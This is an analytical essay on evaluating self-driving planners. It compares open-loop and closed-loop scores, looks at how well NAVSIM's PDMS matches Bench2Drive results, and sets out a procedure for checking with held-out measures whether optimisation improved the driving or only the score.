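PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the lane centre and the car's own recent motion, so it can't detect other road users. It still had the highest open-loop score of all the planners in the comparison. In closed-loop driving, small errors in its plans accumulate, and the car can leave the road. For the Intelligent Driver Model, another planner, reducing the maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised the open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered the closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

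A planner's open-loop score can improve without any change in how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid follows PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan, then uses a small network to bring the later positions closer to what a human would do. The simulated controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which ranked planners by the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores.

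These results are evidence against scoring a planner by its distance from a recorded drive. The first version of NAVSIM's score, PDMS, is also open-loop, but it measures collisions, progress and other outcomes. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether PDMS predicts results on Bench2Drive's 220 short closed-loop routes. They collected published results for 15 planners, but only eight had complete data.

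| Planner | PDMS | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is strong evidence that a large difference in PDMS usually corresponds to a difference in closed-loop results. It is weaker evidence about small differences between good planners, since the correlation among the five with the highest PDMS is only 0.60. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, and most of the published figures come from a single run.

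Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded drive and driving performance across seven planners, but the values in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so their conclusion that this distance doesn't reliably predict driving performance still holds.

SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the match between PDMS and Bench2Drive. It scores best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, and ranks third on PDMS, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to cautious driving, which would incur penalties for slowness in closed loop. This explanation doesn't fit their data well, because Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 both beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive despite making less progress in NAVSIM. They also describe their version of the driving score as leaving out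 penalties for low speed and relaxing the time limit.

Progress had the highest correlation of any single component, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The planners' collision scores differ little, ranging only from 97.8 to 99.5, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that safety is less important than progress. All eight planners score at least 99.9 for comfort, so these data can't show whether comfort matters.

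Multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress scores gives a correlation of 0.90, and including time-to-collision and comfort leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that these two terms currently add little to the ranking of top planners. Removing them from a training reward would be riskier. All these planners already keep a reasonable time-to-collision, but one trained on a reward without that term might not.

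A correlation across planners doesn't show what happens when training raises one planner's score. Zhu and colleagues found that the same training made three planners better or worse depending on how the simulator executed their plans. Bench2Drive's driving score is also a proxy, with its own penalties for collisions and other infractions, so its agreement with PDMS partly reflects what the two scores have in common.

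Testing on real roads removes the need for a simulator, but evaluators still have to choose a measure. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report how far their cars drove per disengagement, meaning each time a safety driver took over or the automated system switched off. A cautious safety driver who takes over early makes this number worse but may prevent collisions. The same caution may therefore improve distance per collision, so the two measures are more informative together. Neither measures passengers' comfort or the fright of a cyclist whom the car passes too closely.

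Measuring how often rare events happen also requires a great deal of driving. All 12,146 four-second scenes in NAVSIM's test set add up to 13.5 hours, or about 400 km at 30 km/h. If a planner completed every scene without a collision, the usual 95% statistical bound would rule out only collision rates above about one per 135 km. The scenes are harder than average driving, so this figure is only loosely comparable to rates on ordinary roads, but a perfect benchmark result would still be far too little evidence to show that a planner is as safe as a human driver.

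### Rechecking after optimisation

A check made before optimisation covers only the trajectories the designer thought of or had recorded. The following procedure repeats the check on the trajectories the optimised planner produces.

1. Before optimising, record how the current planner drives in a fixed set of scenes. Choose some held-out measures, which neither training nor tuning will use, and decide how large a decline in each would be acceptable.
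2. Optimise the planner, then run the old and new versions in the same scenes.
3. Calculate the official score for both, along with the held-out measures.
4. Repeat the comparison with another controller, with traffic that reacts, and with the car starting slightly off its intended path.
5. Show people pairs of old and new trajectories without telling them which is which.
6. When bad behaviour appears, edit the trajectory just enough to remove it and compare the scores of the two versions.
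7. Correct the cost or the planner and start again, replacing any held-out measure that influenced the correction.

For a planner trained on PDMS, the held-out measures could include compliance with driving direction, room left for cyclists at different speeds, peak jerk and how much successive plans differ. Setting acceptable limits for these measures before seeing the score makes it harder to excuse a decline in them if the score rises sharply.

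The third step should use the official score because the training objective may differ from it. A learned scorer can mispredict the official score, and developers may have simplified it for training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training directly on a product of hard gates can give the learner too little guidance and make training unstable, which is a reason to train on a different objective.

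Comparing the score with the held-out measures helps to locate a fault.

| | Held-out measures improve | Held-out measures decline |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | The driving has probably improved | The score probably omits or underweights something |
| Score falls | The score may penalise good driving | Training or search has probably failed |

Many publications lack the information for this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with shaped rewards, and only three of them reported the total reward that the trained planners earned. For the other five, readers often can't tell whether a planner crashed because it failed to optimise its reward or because the reward was wrong.

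A developer who tests ten independent measures at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one change where none exists. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied the Holm adjustment, which requires stronger evidence when there are more measures. With ten measures, the clearest change must be significant at the 0.5% level, the next at the 0.56% level, and so on. They also estimated uncertainty by resampling the original recordings as well as individual scenes, because scenes from the same recording tend to be similar.

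The fourth step tests whether the gains depend on one way of running the planner. The second stage of NAVSIM's newer version covers part of this because, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes it, that stage tests whether the planner can correct itself. It doesn't replace a test with another controller, since both stages use the same simulated controller.

People can't watch every trajectory, so the choice of pairs matters. Scenes where the score rose most are good for finding loopholes, and scenes where a held-out measure fell may show what got worse as the score improved. A random sample is also necessary to estimate how common a problem is and to find faults that don't affect any existing measure. The judges should not be the developers, and several judges should review at least some of the same pairs to show how much they disagree.

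The sixth step is to edit a trajectory, which is how Knox and colleagues confirm a loophole. Suppose the new planner passes too close to parked vans. The designer moves its path outwards and changes as little else as possible. If people prefer the edited trajectory but it scores lower, the score rewards passing too close, and more training won't help. If the edited trajectory scores higher, the planner has missed a better option, and stronger optimisation may fix the problem.

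### When a held-out measure stops being independent

A held-out measure provides independent evidence only as long as nobody uses it to optimise the planner, and choosing between planners by their scores is already a form of optimisation. If a developer trains 20 versions that drive equally well and measures each with a random error of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring version will appear about 0.9 points better than average. This advantage would disappear in new scenes, so a final test on unused scenes is enough to correct the error.

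Testing on new scenes can't detect a change that raises a planner's score without improving its driving. PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score stays high in any scene, because it comes from changing a part of the plan that the car never executes. Open-loop accuracy might have been an informative held-out check on PDM-Closed, which scored low on it. Once the developers had added a network to raise that score, a high value was evidence only that the network worked. Detecting this kind of gain requires a different measure, such as whether the car's actual motion has changed.

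A developer may still be right to add a held-out measure to the cost function. If the car passes parked vans too closely, a clearance term will probably improve its driving. But clearance is then no longer independent evidence of that improvement, so the developer would need another measure, such as ratings from cyclists the car has passed.
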